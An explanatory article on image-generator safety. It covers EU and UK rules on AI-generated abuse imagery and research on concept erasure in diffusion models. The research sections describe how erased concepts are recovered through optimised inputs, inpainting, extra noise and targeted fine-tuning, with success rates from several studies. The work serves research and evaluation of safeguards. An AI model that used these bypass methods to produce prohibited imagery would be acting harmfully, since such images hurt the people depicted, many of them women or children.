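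If the service closed accounts after 20 blocked requests, almost no one would lose an account by chance. If it blocked 30% of the requests from a user trying to get images of dogs, that user would reach the limit after about 67 tries on average.

But some customers get more false alarms than others. An illustrator who draws wolves might have 10% of her pictures blocked and reach the limit of 20 in a typical month. Human review before a suspension would protect her, because a reviewer would see the mistake at once. However, it also requires employees to look at customers' work and the operator to store pictures and conversations for longer.

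### The cost to legitimate users

An operator can make each of these measures stricter, but the *OVERT* tests showed that stricter measures also block many harmless requests from ordinary users. OpenAI has sometimes decided that its blocks went too far. DALL·E 3 declined requests that named a public figure. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it lifted its general block on adult public figures, kept narrower rules against harmful depictions and let public figures opt out. Joanne Jang, who then led the company's work on model behaviour, described the change as a move from blanket refusals to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

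The new policy allows satire and historical illustration that the old one blocked, but it is harder to enforce. A filter that blocks every named politician mainly has to recognise the person, while a filter enforcing the new policy must also judge whether the scene is misleading. The 2026 study of disguised requests for political images tested only systems that had to make this judgment, so it can't show how much the policy change contributed to their failures.

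### What the EU now requires

The EU ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Providers may not put a system on the EU market if it is intended to make either kind of material.

A general image generator has another purpose, so the ban applies to it only if two conditions are met. The prohibited material must be "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system must lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" that material. Authorities judging the safeguards must take "reasonably foreseeable misuse" into account. The provider must also have measures "to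 correct observed or reported misuse".

The law therefore allows a model to keep a capability if the system around it has adequate safeguards. The recitals, the introductory passages that help to interpret the articles, confirm that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. They mention data cleaning, refusal training, prompt filters, output controls and abuse detection as possible safeguards, but no single one is compulsory.

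According to the same recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them without significant technical modification. A bypass that relies only on wording seems to fit that description, so a provider probably can't defend a weak filter by arguing that users had to disguise their requests.

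The regulation does not set a maximum failure rate, so a provider whose safeguards fail on 1% of adversarial prompts can't tell from the regulation alone whether they "reliably prevent" the material. The Brussels Times reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

The duty to correct misuse may matter more in practice than the initial standard, because researchers and users keep finding new bypasses. The pictures from Mindgard's ChatGPT prompt were probably outside the ban, because they did not show real people. But a provider could be in breach if it responded to a report about intimate pictures of a real person with a block as easy to evade as OpenAI's first one. According to the recitals, the way a provider distributes an open-source model affects which corrections are reasonable.

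A deployer, broadly someone who uses a system professionally, breaks the ban by using the system in order to make the prohibited material, including by getting around its safeguards. Generating the material by accident does not break the ban.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court. But in June, Soares reported that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers they needed. Enforcement may be uneven at first, and it is too early for decisions clarifying what "reasonable and adequate" means.

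### Permission to test in the UK

Outside tests like those of White Circle and Mindgard are legally risky when they concern child sexual abuse material, because a tester who succeeds in producing an image may commit a crime. As a result, developers could not identify when their safeguards failed or verify that their improvements worked, according to a UK government policy paper from November 2025.

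The UK government's solution, announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, was to let ministers authorise testing by AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet. Regulations could then give authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences.

Parliament included this power in the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). A factsheet on the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* calls it the Technology Testing Defence. It allows the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to possess generators of this material for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what the models can do. An organisation needs this permission to be protected, even if it has a good reason to test.

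Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a program for creating child sexual abuse images, with a sentence of up to five years in prison. The section provides defences for preventing or investigating crime and for the work of the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The official legislation website still listed it as not in force in late August 2026.

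The offence covers things "made or adapted for use" in creating such images. That wording does not seem to cover an ordinary generator that could produce them as a by-product of its general training, though a court might have to decide. The EU ban, by contrast, can apply to a general product whose safeguards are inadequate. According to its recitals, the ban should not prevent red teaming to check compliance where national law provides a defence.

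Researchers who don't have permission to test with the prohibited material itself have to use a stand-in, as *Modal Aphasia* did with pictures of feet. A stand-in can reveal a weakness in a method, but the failure rate measured with it may be a poor estimate of the rate for the prohibited material, since White Circle's rates varied widely between kinds of prohibited content.

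## Does erasing a concept from a trained model remove it?

Concept erasure, unlike a filter, changes the image model itself, so it can change $d(x)$, the chance that request $x$ produces a dog. If the dog company could bring $d(x)$ close to zero for every request, a filter's failure to recognise a request would hardly matter. In most experiments, erasure makes $d(x)$ small for requests that name the concept but leaves it much larger for some other inputs.

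### ESD: predicting away from the concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs only a short description of the concept, such as "dog", and no pictures. The developers make two copies of the trained model, freeze one, and train the other towards a target that they compute from the frozen copy:

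$$\Phi_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \Phi_0(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\bigl(\Phi_0(z_t, c) - \Phi_0(z_t, \varnothing)\bigr)$$

Here $\Phi_0$ is the frozen copy's noise prediction, $\Phi_\theta$ is the prediction of the copy in training, $c$ is the encoded word "dog", and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. ESD subtracts the difference in the large brackets, which the guidance formula adds. In the earlier example, where the predictions for one cell were 0.2 without the request and 0.5 with it, $\eta = 1$ gives a new target of 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1.

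The method has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the words of the request enter the calculation. ESD-u changes the other layers. These help determine what a car looks like, for example, even if the request doesn't contain the word "car". When the researchers erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x affected mainly requests that named him, while ESD-u also removed traces of his style from pictures in other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-u for nudity, which can appear in pictures even when the request doesn't mention it.

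The paper derives its method from the aim of making every picture of the concept less likely, but the training target specifies only what the model should predict when given the concept's name. The abstract nevertheless says that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", while the introduction says only that users cannot easily get around it.

### UCE: editing the link between words and pictures

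A second method, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), needs no training and takes less than a minute. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, describe how it replaces two matrices, or tables of weights, in the cross-attention layers. One matrix helps to determine which parts of the picture a word affects, and the other determines what the word contributes there. For each, UCE finds the new matrix $W$ that minimises

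$$\sum_{i \in E}\lVert W c_i - W_0 c_i^{*}\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \sum_{j \in P}\lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j\rVert_2^2$$

$W_0$ is the original matrix, $E$ is a list of concepts to erase, and $P$ is a list of concepts to preserve. Each $c_i$ is the encoded name of a concept to erase, and $c_i^{*}$ is that of its replacement. Suppose the dog company puts "dog" in $E$ with "animal" as the replacement, and "cat" and "sofa" in $P$. The first sum is small if "dog" now has the effect "animal" used to have, and the second is small if "cat" and "sofa" keep their old effects. Linear algebra gives the best $W$ directly.

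The researchers could erase about 100 artists at once before the pictures deteriorated. They measured quality with FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. The FID was 14.5 for the original model, 15.1 after 100 erasures and 72.4 after 500.

The formula contains only the concepts on the two lists, and UCE does not change the layers that turn a rough shape into fur and paws. So an input on neither list might still lead those layers to draw a dog.

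### Avoidance and removal

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure might work. In *avoidance*, the word no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model can still draw the concept if something else leads it there. In *removal*, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept, whatever the input. A model with dogs removed might respond to "dog" with the nearest thing it can still draw, perhaps a wolf.

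If the dog company asked its model for a dog and got a picture of a hillside, it couldn't tell from that alone whether the concept had been removed or the model was only avoiding it. Diffusion models produce coherent pictures even from random letters, so a hillside could appear in either case. The company would have to test other inputs.

Removal is also likely to do more damage, because dogs share fur, legs and faces with animals that the company wants to keep.

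### The first recoveries

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested seven erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Without changing the erased model's weights, they used optimisation to find an input, made of numbers rather than words, that made the model draw the concept.

For ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 9.9% of pictures when the request named it and in 57.9% with the optimised input, compared with 77.9% for the unedited model. Two of the seven methods only adjust the generation process, and they were the least effective against plain requests. For the five that change the model's weights, the average rose from 3.5% with plain requests to 50.0% with the optimised input.

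One of the ten objects was a dog breed, the English springer. The unedited model drew recognisable springers 93.6% of the time. After ESD, the rate was 0.2% for plain requests and 48.2% for the optimised input, and after UCE it was 0% and 69.6%. After Forget-Me-Not, it was 0% in both cases. But the optimised input still brought back parachutes in 93.4% of pictures after Forget-Me-Not, so a method's success with one concept doesn't reliably predict its success with another.

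Fifty people also rated how closely pictures matched an artist's style, on a scale from 1 to 5. The erased models' pictures averaged 1.31 without the optimised inputs and 3.7 with them. In the few cases where the attack failed, the model could also produce poor pictures for unrelated requests.

Pham and colleagues suggest that these methods work much like input filters. An erased model responds differently to the concept's name and related wordings, but other inputs still produce the concept. The model itself now has the same gap as a filter that blocks some requests for a dog but misses others that produce one.

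The attack required access to the model's components, which customers of a hosted service don't have, so its success rate doesn't show how often those customers would succeed. Someone who has the weights could also train the model further on pictures of the concept, which Pham and colleagues call the trivial way to undo an erasure.

### Seven methods compared

Lu and colleagues erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The objects included churches, parachutes and English springer spaniels, and the styles were those of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Besides UCE and both versions of ESD, they tested four other methods:

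- RECE repeats edits like those of UCE to remove inputs that still produce the concept.
- The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.
- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting noise in pictures of the concept.
- STEREO searches for inputs that recover the concept and then trains the model against them.

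The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object. Two programs produced the optimised inputs. The last column covers concepts the researchers had not erased.

| Method | Erased object, plain request | Erased object, first optimised input | Erased object, second optimised input | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
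| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to work when tested only with plain requests. With the first optimised input, recognition of the erased concept rises from 4.4% to 71.2% for UCE, but only from 0% to 6.3% for STEREO. However, STEREO's accuracy on unrelated concepts is 52.8%, compared with 75.0% for UCE.

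Lu and colleagues give no figure for the unedited model on unrelated concepts, so the table doesn't show how much each method reduced performance. A rough estimate is possible because the unrelated concepts were the other 12 in the study, and in another test the classifier recognised 78.0% of the objects the unedited model drew. If that is a fair baseline, UCE lowered recognition of unrelated concepts by about 3 percentage points and STEREO by about 25.

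Methods that resisted reversal better generally did more damage to unrelated concepts, but the amount of extra damage varied. The first optimised input was less than half as effective against ESD-u as against UCE, and ESD-u scored only 4.6 points lower on unrelated concepts. The task vector method resisted that input about as well as STEREO and did less damage, but the second input recovered more from it.

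The first program was the stronger attack on most models, but on the model erased with gradient ascent it recovered only 0.6%, while the second recovered 6.5%. A developer who tried only the first would have overestimated how well the erasure had worked.

### Tests that supply part of the picture

Lu and colleagues also tried to recover concepts without optimising an input. In the inpainting test, they covered the centre of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill it in. In the completion test, the unedited model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 generation steps and the erased model ran the rest. The third test added extra noise during generation so that the process could reach pictures it would normally miss.

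| Method | Inpainting | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 77.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% | not reported |
| UCE | 69.1% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 69.1% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 68.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 68.5% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| Task vector | 66.8% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| STEREO | 63.8% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
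| Gradient ascent | 61.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

The high inpainting scores may partly reflect the original pictures, because the classifier judged the whole picture and the model filled in only about 19% of it, a hole of 225 by 225 pixels in a picture of 512 by 512. If the hole covers a dog's chest, the head, legs and tail may be enough for the classifier to recognize a dog, whatever the model paints in the hole. Running the classifier on the same pictures with the hole left blank would have shown how much the surroundings contributed, but the paper reports no such control.

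A second score measures how well the content of the hole alone matches the concept's name. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7. The task vector method had resisted the optimised inputs well, but it scored 25.9, close to UCE, and could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*. This score may also overstate what remains, because a model can continue brown fur from the edge of a hole without being able to draw a dog on its own.

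In the completion test, the unedited model had already begun the picture and may have fixed its rough layout. This would help explain why STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% after 5 steps to 21.2% after 10. The early steps can't fully explain the results, since the model treated with gradient ascent received the same kind of start and finished only 3.2% of the pictures recognisably. But that model was also poor at drawing other things. It would help to know how often a model treated this way could finish a church begun by the unedited model if churches were not the concept erased.

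For the extra-noise test, the researchers made 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one that best matched the concept. If each picture had an independent 1% chance of showing the object, the chance of at least one in 24 showing it would be 21%, so the rates in the last column can't be compared with rates for single pictures. Lu and colleagues also argue mathematically that added noise gives the concept some chance of returning, but their argument assumes that traces of the concept remain in the model.

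They classify UCE and both versions of ESD as avoidance, and gradient ascent as the clearest case of removal. Task vectors and STEREO fall between the two because they resist optimised inputs better than some kinds of visual context. They also compared what the models drew in place of an erased concept. ESD gave varied replacements, while gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one alternative, as expected if the nearest remaining concept replaced the erased one. They accept that avoidance can sometimes produce a single alternative too.

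### Does the optimised input teach the concept?

The optimisation program learns from example pictures of the concept, so the input it finds might contain information that the model lacks. A person who had never seen a dog could draw something like one from a good enough description. Similarly, a model given an optimised input might compose a dog from concepts that were not erased, such as wolves, foxes and floppy ears.

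Some results suggest that optimised inputs add information. After Pham and colleagues erased garbage trucks with UCE, the optimised input produced recognisable trucks 89.6% of the time, compared with 83.2% for a plain request to the unedited model. People also rated the recovered art styles as closer to the artists' work than the unedited model's pictures were. An input that only restored the old link would probably not do better than the original word.

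Pham and colleagues anticipated the objection and ran two controls. First, they used their method to try to produce four film characters with the unedited model. Sonic and Miles Morales appear often in LAION-5B, while searches found few or no pictures of Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. The method worked much worse for the two rare characters. Second, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving zeros out of the training data for one. The method reproduced zeros less well with that model.

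Both controls support the view that the attack mostly reveals what a model has already learned. But the researchers show example pictures without success rates, and the controls cover only four characters and one digit. A model of handwritten digits also has far fewer concepts to combine than Stable Diffusion does.

They also found that inputs optimised on the erased models worked in the original model, and took this as evidence that erasure only moves a concept to a different input. This evidence is weaker, because an input that described a dog in terms of wolves and foxes would also work in the original model.

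The low rates for STEREO and gradient ascent show that an optimised input can't make every model draw the concept. But these two models were also worse at drawing everything else, so they might have failed even when the input described the concept well.

Comparing the erased model with a similar model that never learned the concept would show how much of the concept survived. Researchers would train the same design on the same data without any pictures of dogs, then apply the same attack to both models, with the same example pictures and effort. Suppose the attack produced dogs 70% of the time from the erased model. If it produced them 10% of the time from the dog-free model, most of the recovered ability must have survived the erasure. If it produced them 60% of the time, the attack would be supplying or composing nearly all of that ability. The two models should also be about equally good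 at unrelated concepts.

This control takes a lot of compute for a large model, but Friedrich and colleagues' seven training runs show that it is feasible for a moderately sized one. Until someone runs it, the 71.2% for UCE is good evidence that the edited model can still produce the concept, but it doesn't measure how much of the original learning survived.

It may not matter much to the dog company whether the model retained the concept of a dog or built it from other animals, because a user who obtains a picture of a dog has bypassed the rule either way.

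### Recovery without any text

If an erasure method only redirects words, a test that uses no words might bypass it. *TINA+* (2026) describes such a test, which works backwards from a picture to the random noise from which the erased model would draw it, given an empty request. Here too, a close resemblance does not by itself prove that the model kept the concept because, as *TINA+* notes, the search can overfit the picture. The test therefore restricts the search to paths that resemble ordinary generation.

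*VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to models from which developers had erased Van Gogh's style. The test succeeded 76% of the time on the unedited model, 60% after erasure with ESD and 46% after erasure with STEREO. Six attacks that used words or optimised inputs succeeded against STEREO at most 4% of the time. STEREO closed nearly all the routes through text but left much of the visual route open, which fits Lu and colleagues' view that it lies between avoidance and removal.

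VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues' own method, aims to close both routes. For each picture that shows the concept, the developers make an edited version without it. They then train the model to steer its output towards the edited version, whether the request is the original one or empty. The dog company might pair a photograph of a dog on a sofa with one that has a cushion in the dog's place.

All seven attacks on Van Gogh's style had a success rate of 0% against VisualErase. The highest rate was 8% for a celebrity's likeness and 0.1% for nudity. The model's FID on everyday captions was 14.7, compared with 14.0 for the unedited model.

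If later tests confirm the results for VisualErase, strong erasure may not have to reduce image quality as much as STEREO and gradient ascent suggest. But Xiang's team developed both VisualErase and the TINA+ test it passes, and nobody has had much time to design an attack specifically against it. The Van Gogh figures are nearly all multiples of 2%, as they would be if each came from 50 attempts. In that case, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

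The results also differ between research teams. When Xiang and colleagues used Pham and colleagues' attack on ESD, they recovered Van Gogh's style only 8% of the time, but participants in the 2023 study found recovered styles convincing. The two teams judged success differently, and one of them tested only a single artist.

### What robust erasure costs

Some other recent methods try to resist attacks with less damage to the model. *SuMa* (2025) maps a concept to a similar one, such as a garbage truck to a semi-trailer truck, and reports resistance comparable to STEREO's with better pictures. The method in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) takes only four minutes per concept, but the paper reports that it remains vulnerable to the attack of Pham and colleagues.

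How much damage erasure appears to do depends on what researchers measure. In Xiang and colleagues' test with 30,000 everyday captions, STEREO had an FID of 15.8, only slightly worse than the unedited model, but the 52.8% accuracy in Lu and colleagues' test suggests serious damage. The two teams erased different concepts, which may explain part of the difference.

Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) found in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* that existing methods can preserve general subjects while damaging concepts closely related to the erased one. For instance, erasing Barack Obama can damage pictures of Will Smith. If the dog company tested its model only on kitchens and street scenes, it might not notice that customers who asked for wolves now received much worse pictures.

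Their own method pushes the concept away from its original representation but limits how far it can drift from that of a more general concept. For example, "dog" might start with a similarity of 0.9 to "animal". Their setting requires it to keep at least 40% of that, so the similarity should not fall below 0.36. They report a better balance between erasure and preservation for celebrities, art styles and characters such as Mickey Mouse. They did not design the method to resist attacks, but suggest combining it with a search like STEREO's for inputs that recover the erased concept.

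### Newer image models

Most of these recovery rates come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, and not all of the erasure methods work unchanged on newer designs. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found the original ESD incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version adapted for flow-matching models, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) also includes ESD among its comparison methods.

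UCE is easier to transfer because, according to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it works with any design that has the right kind of cross-attention layers. The same paper describes MACE, a related method that can erase up to 100 concepts, as unsuitable for autoregressive models such as GPT-4o's image generator. Chatthee and colleagues also applied their method to FLUX.

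A method that can be applied to a newer model may have a different recovery rate on it. A more capable model might have more ways to reach an erased concept, or more concepts that can be combined to produce it. These possibilities are reasons for caution in applying the 2022 figures to newer models, but they aren't evidence that the newer rates are higher.

### Adding safety guidance to an erased model

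An operator might hope to make up for incomplete erasure by steering the model away from the concept during generation as well. Methods such as Schramowski and colleagues' Safe Latent Diffusion do this with a list of unwanted words. At each step, the program subtracts a multiple of

$$\Phi_\theta(z_t, c_n) - \Phi_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$$

where $c_n$ is the encoded list. In the unedited model, this difference points towards the concept, so subtracting it steers the picture away.

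Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain why prompt-based guidance can fail on an erased model. The guidance subtracts the difference between the model's prediction for the unwanted words and its prediction for an empty prompt. If erasure has made those predictions the same for "dog", the difference is zero, and the guidance does nothing to stop an unusual input that still produces a dog.

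Researchers tested two guidance methods on a model erased at four strengths, using 95 adversarial prompts for nudity and 150 prompts for violence. At the strongest setting, the erased model alone avoided violent pictures for 60.7% of prompts. Adding guidance lowered this to 56.0% with one method and 54.0% with the other. At the next strongest setting, guidance raised the avoidance rate for violence from 75.3% to 77.3% with one method and 78.7% with the other. For nudity at that setting, one method raised the avoidance rate from 92.6% to 93.7%, a difference of one prompt, and the other lowered it to 84.2%.

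The paper's title overstates the problem for weaker erasure. At the weakest setting, the rate for violence rose from 18.7% to 58.0% or 57.3%. The model presumably still responded to the unwanted words enough for the guidance to work.

Shin and colleagues then replaced the list of words with an optimised input of the kind that Pham and colleagues had used for attacks. The guidance now avoided nudity for 93.7% to 100% of prompts at every erasure strength. The pictures also differed more from those of the original model, so some of the improvement meant losing part of what the user had asked for. An operator has to find a new input for each erased model, although one input worked well across the four versions in this study. The method also requires a collection of the prohibited pictures, which would be illegal to hold for some kinds of content.

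## What can fine-tuning restore once the weights are public?

The attacks on erased models used unusual inputs and left the weights unchanged. Someone who downloads a model can also change its weights by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small set of new examples. They can also turn off the model's filters, so a safety change in the weights is the only protection that necessarily comes with the file. Fine-tuning can reverse that change, sometimes by accident.

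### Why further training can undo a safety change

A safety change usually alters a model much less than its original training did. UCE, for example, edits only the cross-attention layers.

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before the safety change, $\delta$ the safety change, and $u$ the change from later fine-tuning. The final weights are $\theta_0 + \delta + u$, and the share of the safety change that fine-tuning has cancelled is

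$$s = -\frac{u \cdot \delta}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $u \cdot \delta$ means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two weights and the safety change is (0.3, −0.4). If fine-tuning changes the weights by (−0.1, 0.3), it cancels 0.15 / 0.25, or 60%, of the safety change. If it changes them by (0.4, 0.3), it cancels nothing, because that change is at right angles to the safety change. The value of $s$ is only a rough guide to what the model will draw, since it may start drawing dogs again well before $s$ reaches 1.

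Fine-tuning on harmless pictures can restore an erased concept because erasure tends to damage neighbouring concepts too. If the dog company's erasure also made the model worse at drawing wolves, a user who fine-tunes it on photographs of wolves will repair that damage. Some of the same weights help to draw dogs, so the repair may bring dogs back even if none of the photographs shows one.

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call the return of an erased concept after fine-tuning "concept resurgence". They show that in a simplified, linear diffusion model, some resurgence is inevitable if fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that overlap at all with those that erasure changed. The amount also depends on the shape of the training error around the current weights, because a small push can move the weights a long way where the error is nearly flat. Real image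 generators aren't linear, so this analysis helps explain the effect but doesn't predict its size.

### Fine-tuning on harmless pictures

Suriyakumar and colleagues also measured resurgence in Stable Diffusion for seven erasure methods. They erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. In a separate test, they erased automobiles, ships and birds and fine-tuned on a random set of objects. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept when the request named it.

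| Method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after fine-tuning | Objects, after erasure | Objects, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

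EraseDiff had removed all recognisable traces of the celebrities, but after fine-tuning the classifier recognised them in more than two thirds of the pictures. SalUn and SDD had erased some of the concepts poorly, so the final rates for those concepts are weaker evidence of what fine-tuning restored.

UCE's erasure largely survived fine-tuning, which is surprising because optimised inputs recovered concepts from it more easily than from any other method that Lu and colleagues tested. A change can survive unrelated fine-tuning because that fine-tuning moves the weights in other directions, even if the concept is still easy to recover by other means. UCE also had little protection to lose in a test with prompts for unsafe content, where a classifier judged 64.9% of the pictures unsafe after erasure and 67.0% after fine-tuning.

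In a few cases, an erased concept returned when the prompt didn't ask for it. For example, after automobiles were erased and the model was fine-tuned, a prompt for an airplane could produce an automobile. Four methods, including UCE, had this problem on at least one of the object tests.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, studied a similar question with human judges. They used UCE to make models safer, fine-tuned them on cartoon pictures unrelated to the edit, and compared the results for 50 prompts from a collection designed to test for unsafe output. These are the counts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, where "blocked" means that the model's own safety checker replaced the picture with a black one:

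| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Edited | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Edited, then fully fine-tuned | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned by a lighter method | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Edited, then fine-tuned by another lighter method | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The edit reduced the number of visibly unsafe pictures from 10 to 2, and fine-tuning raised it to between 5 and 11. These counts are hard to interpret because they leave out the blocked pictures. If all the blocked pictures were unsafe, the original model produced 18 unsafe pictures, the edited model 9, and the three fine-tuned versions 8, 15 and 5. By that count, only one of the three kinds of fine-tuning made the edited model produce more unsafe pictures. Two of the three also increased the number of safe pictures.

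The results for FLUX are easier to interpret because the checker blocked nothing. The original model produced 11 unsafe pictures, the edited one 3, and the edited and fine-tuned one 7. He and colleagues also fine-tuned an unedited model, which produced 9, so little of the edit's benefit remained after fine-tuning. However, a difference of four pictures out of 50 could easily be chance. The researchers rated the pictures themselves, although they agreed well in a pilot test (Fleiss' kappa of 0.717).

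The paper's conclusion that edits generally fail to persist is too strong for some of its results. An edit to reduce gender stereotypes in pictures of six professions lowered the average score from 0.77 to 0.55. After four kinds of fine-tuning, the average was between 0.49 and 0.61, still much closer to the edited model's score than to the original's.

Fine-tuning can accidentally undo safety changes even if the weights never leave the company. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out that some companies let customers fine-tune a model through a programming interface, and that harmless training data can weaken the model's safety changes. Checking each customer's pictures for prohibited content would not prevent this. The company can still test the new version, repeat the safety edit if necessary, and keep its filters on. A furniture shop that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its catalogue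 may not know to do any of this.

### Fine-tuning that targets the erased concept

A user who wants the concept back can aim the training at it. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, did this with ten kinds of object that they had erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One approach trained the erased model on example pictures of the object. The other reversed the aim of ESD, strengthening the model's response to the object's name instead of weakening it. The average recognition rates were as follows:

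| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversing the aim of ESD | After training on example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The paper's text gives 59.03% where the table has 48.8%, but the results for the ten objects average 48.8%.

For English springers, the original model's rate was 89.3%. ESD reduced it to 0%, and fine-tuning restored it to 89.8% by reversal and 82.3% with example pictures. UCE reduced it to 1.5%, and the same two approaches raised it to 53.0% and 75.5%, respectively. In a timing test with one object, each approach took less than seven minutes. If the dog company had relied on either erasure method, someone with the published weights could probably have undone most of the erasure in an afternoon.

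Success varied widely between objects. UCE had barely erased golf balls, which the classifier still recognised 68.5% of the time. Training on example pictures reduced this to 15.0%. For tench, a kind of fish, the reversal approach restored the original rate after ESD but reached only 4.5% after UCE. Liu and Zhang kept both approaches simple and didn't try to maximise recovery, so a more determined attacker might do better.

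### Restoring a concept or teaching it again

Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased concepts were dormant, meaning the model still contained what it had learned about them. Their recovery rates can't establish this, because fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. People fine-tune image generators to draw their own pets, which were never in the original training data. If training on photographs of dogs makes an erased model draw dogs, the model may have recovered an old ability, learned a new one from the photographs, or both.

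A dormant concept should return quickly under fine-tuning, but a model that already draws wolves and foxes may also learn dogs quickly, so fast recovery doesn't show that the concept was dormant. As with optimised inputs, researchers would need to fine-tune a similar model that had never learned the concept in the same way and compare the results. Liu and Zhang did not make this comparison.

Some of their results suggest that the example pictures did teach the model. After ESD and UCE erased five painters' styles, the researchers scored new pictures on their similarity to each style. With ESD, the average score was 0.219 before erasure, 0.093 after it, and 0.666 after training on example pictures. For Caravaggio, the score went from 0.226 in the original model to 0.971 after that training. Restoring the old ability alone should not have produced scores so far above the original model's. The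 fine-tuned models may have copied features of the example paintings very closely.

The reversal approach brought the average for the same models back to 0.217, almost exactly the original level. The paper doesn't make clear whether the original model or the erased one supplied the predictions used as training targets. If the original did, the training may have copied its knowledge into the erased model rather than restored knowledge the erased model still had.

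The celebrity test by Suriyakumar and colleagues is better evidence for dormancy. Their fine-tuning pictures excluded the erased celebrities, so they could not have taught the model those faces, and a model is unlikely to invent a particular actor's face from pictures of other people. The classifier used to recognize the faces was more than 99% accurate on Stable Diffusion's pictures of celebrities. After EraseDiff had erased the celebrities, fine-tuning raised recognition from 0% to 69.3%, so most of the recovered information must have come from the original training.

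A better erasure method could help developers remove a dormant concept, but it could not stop a user from teaching the model a new one.

### How common are unsafe public models?

Fine-tuning takes some skill and effort, but only one person has to do it. That person can share the result as a *variant*, and everyone else can download it or use it on a website.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined variants published on Civitai and Hugging Face, two large model-sharing platforms. The researchers used names, descriptions and tags to identify variants for making deepfakes of real people, and 96% of these targeted women. Many also appeared intended for producing intimate pictures without consent, which the platforms' terms forbid. The method relied on what uploaders wrote, so it would miss variants with innocent labels, and it didn't test what each variant could draw.

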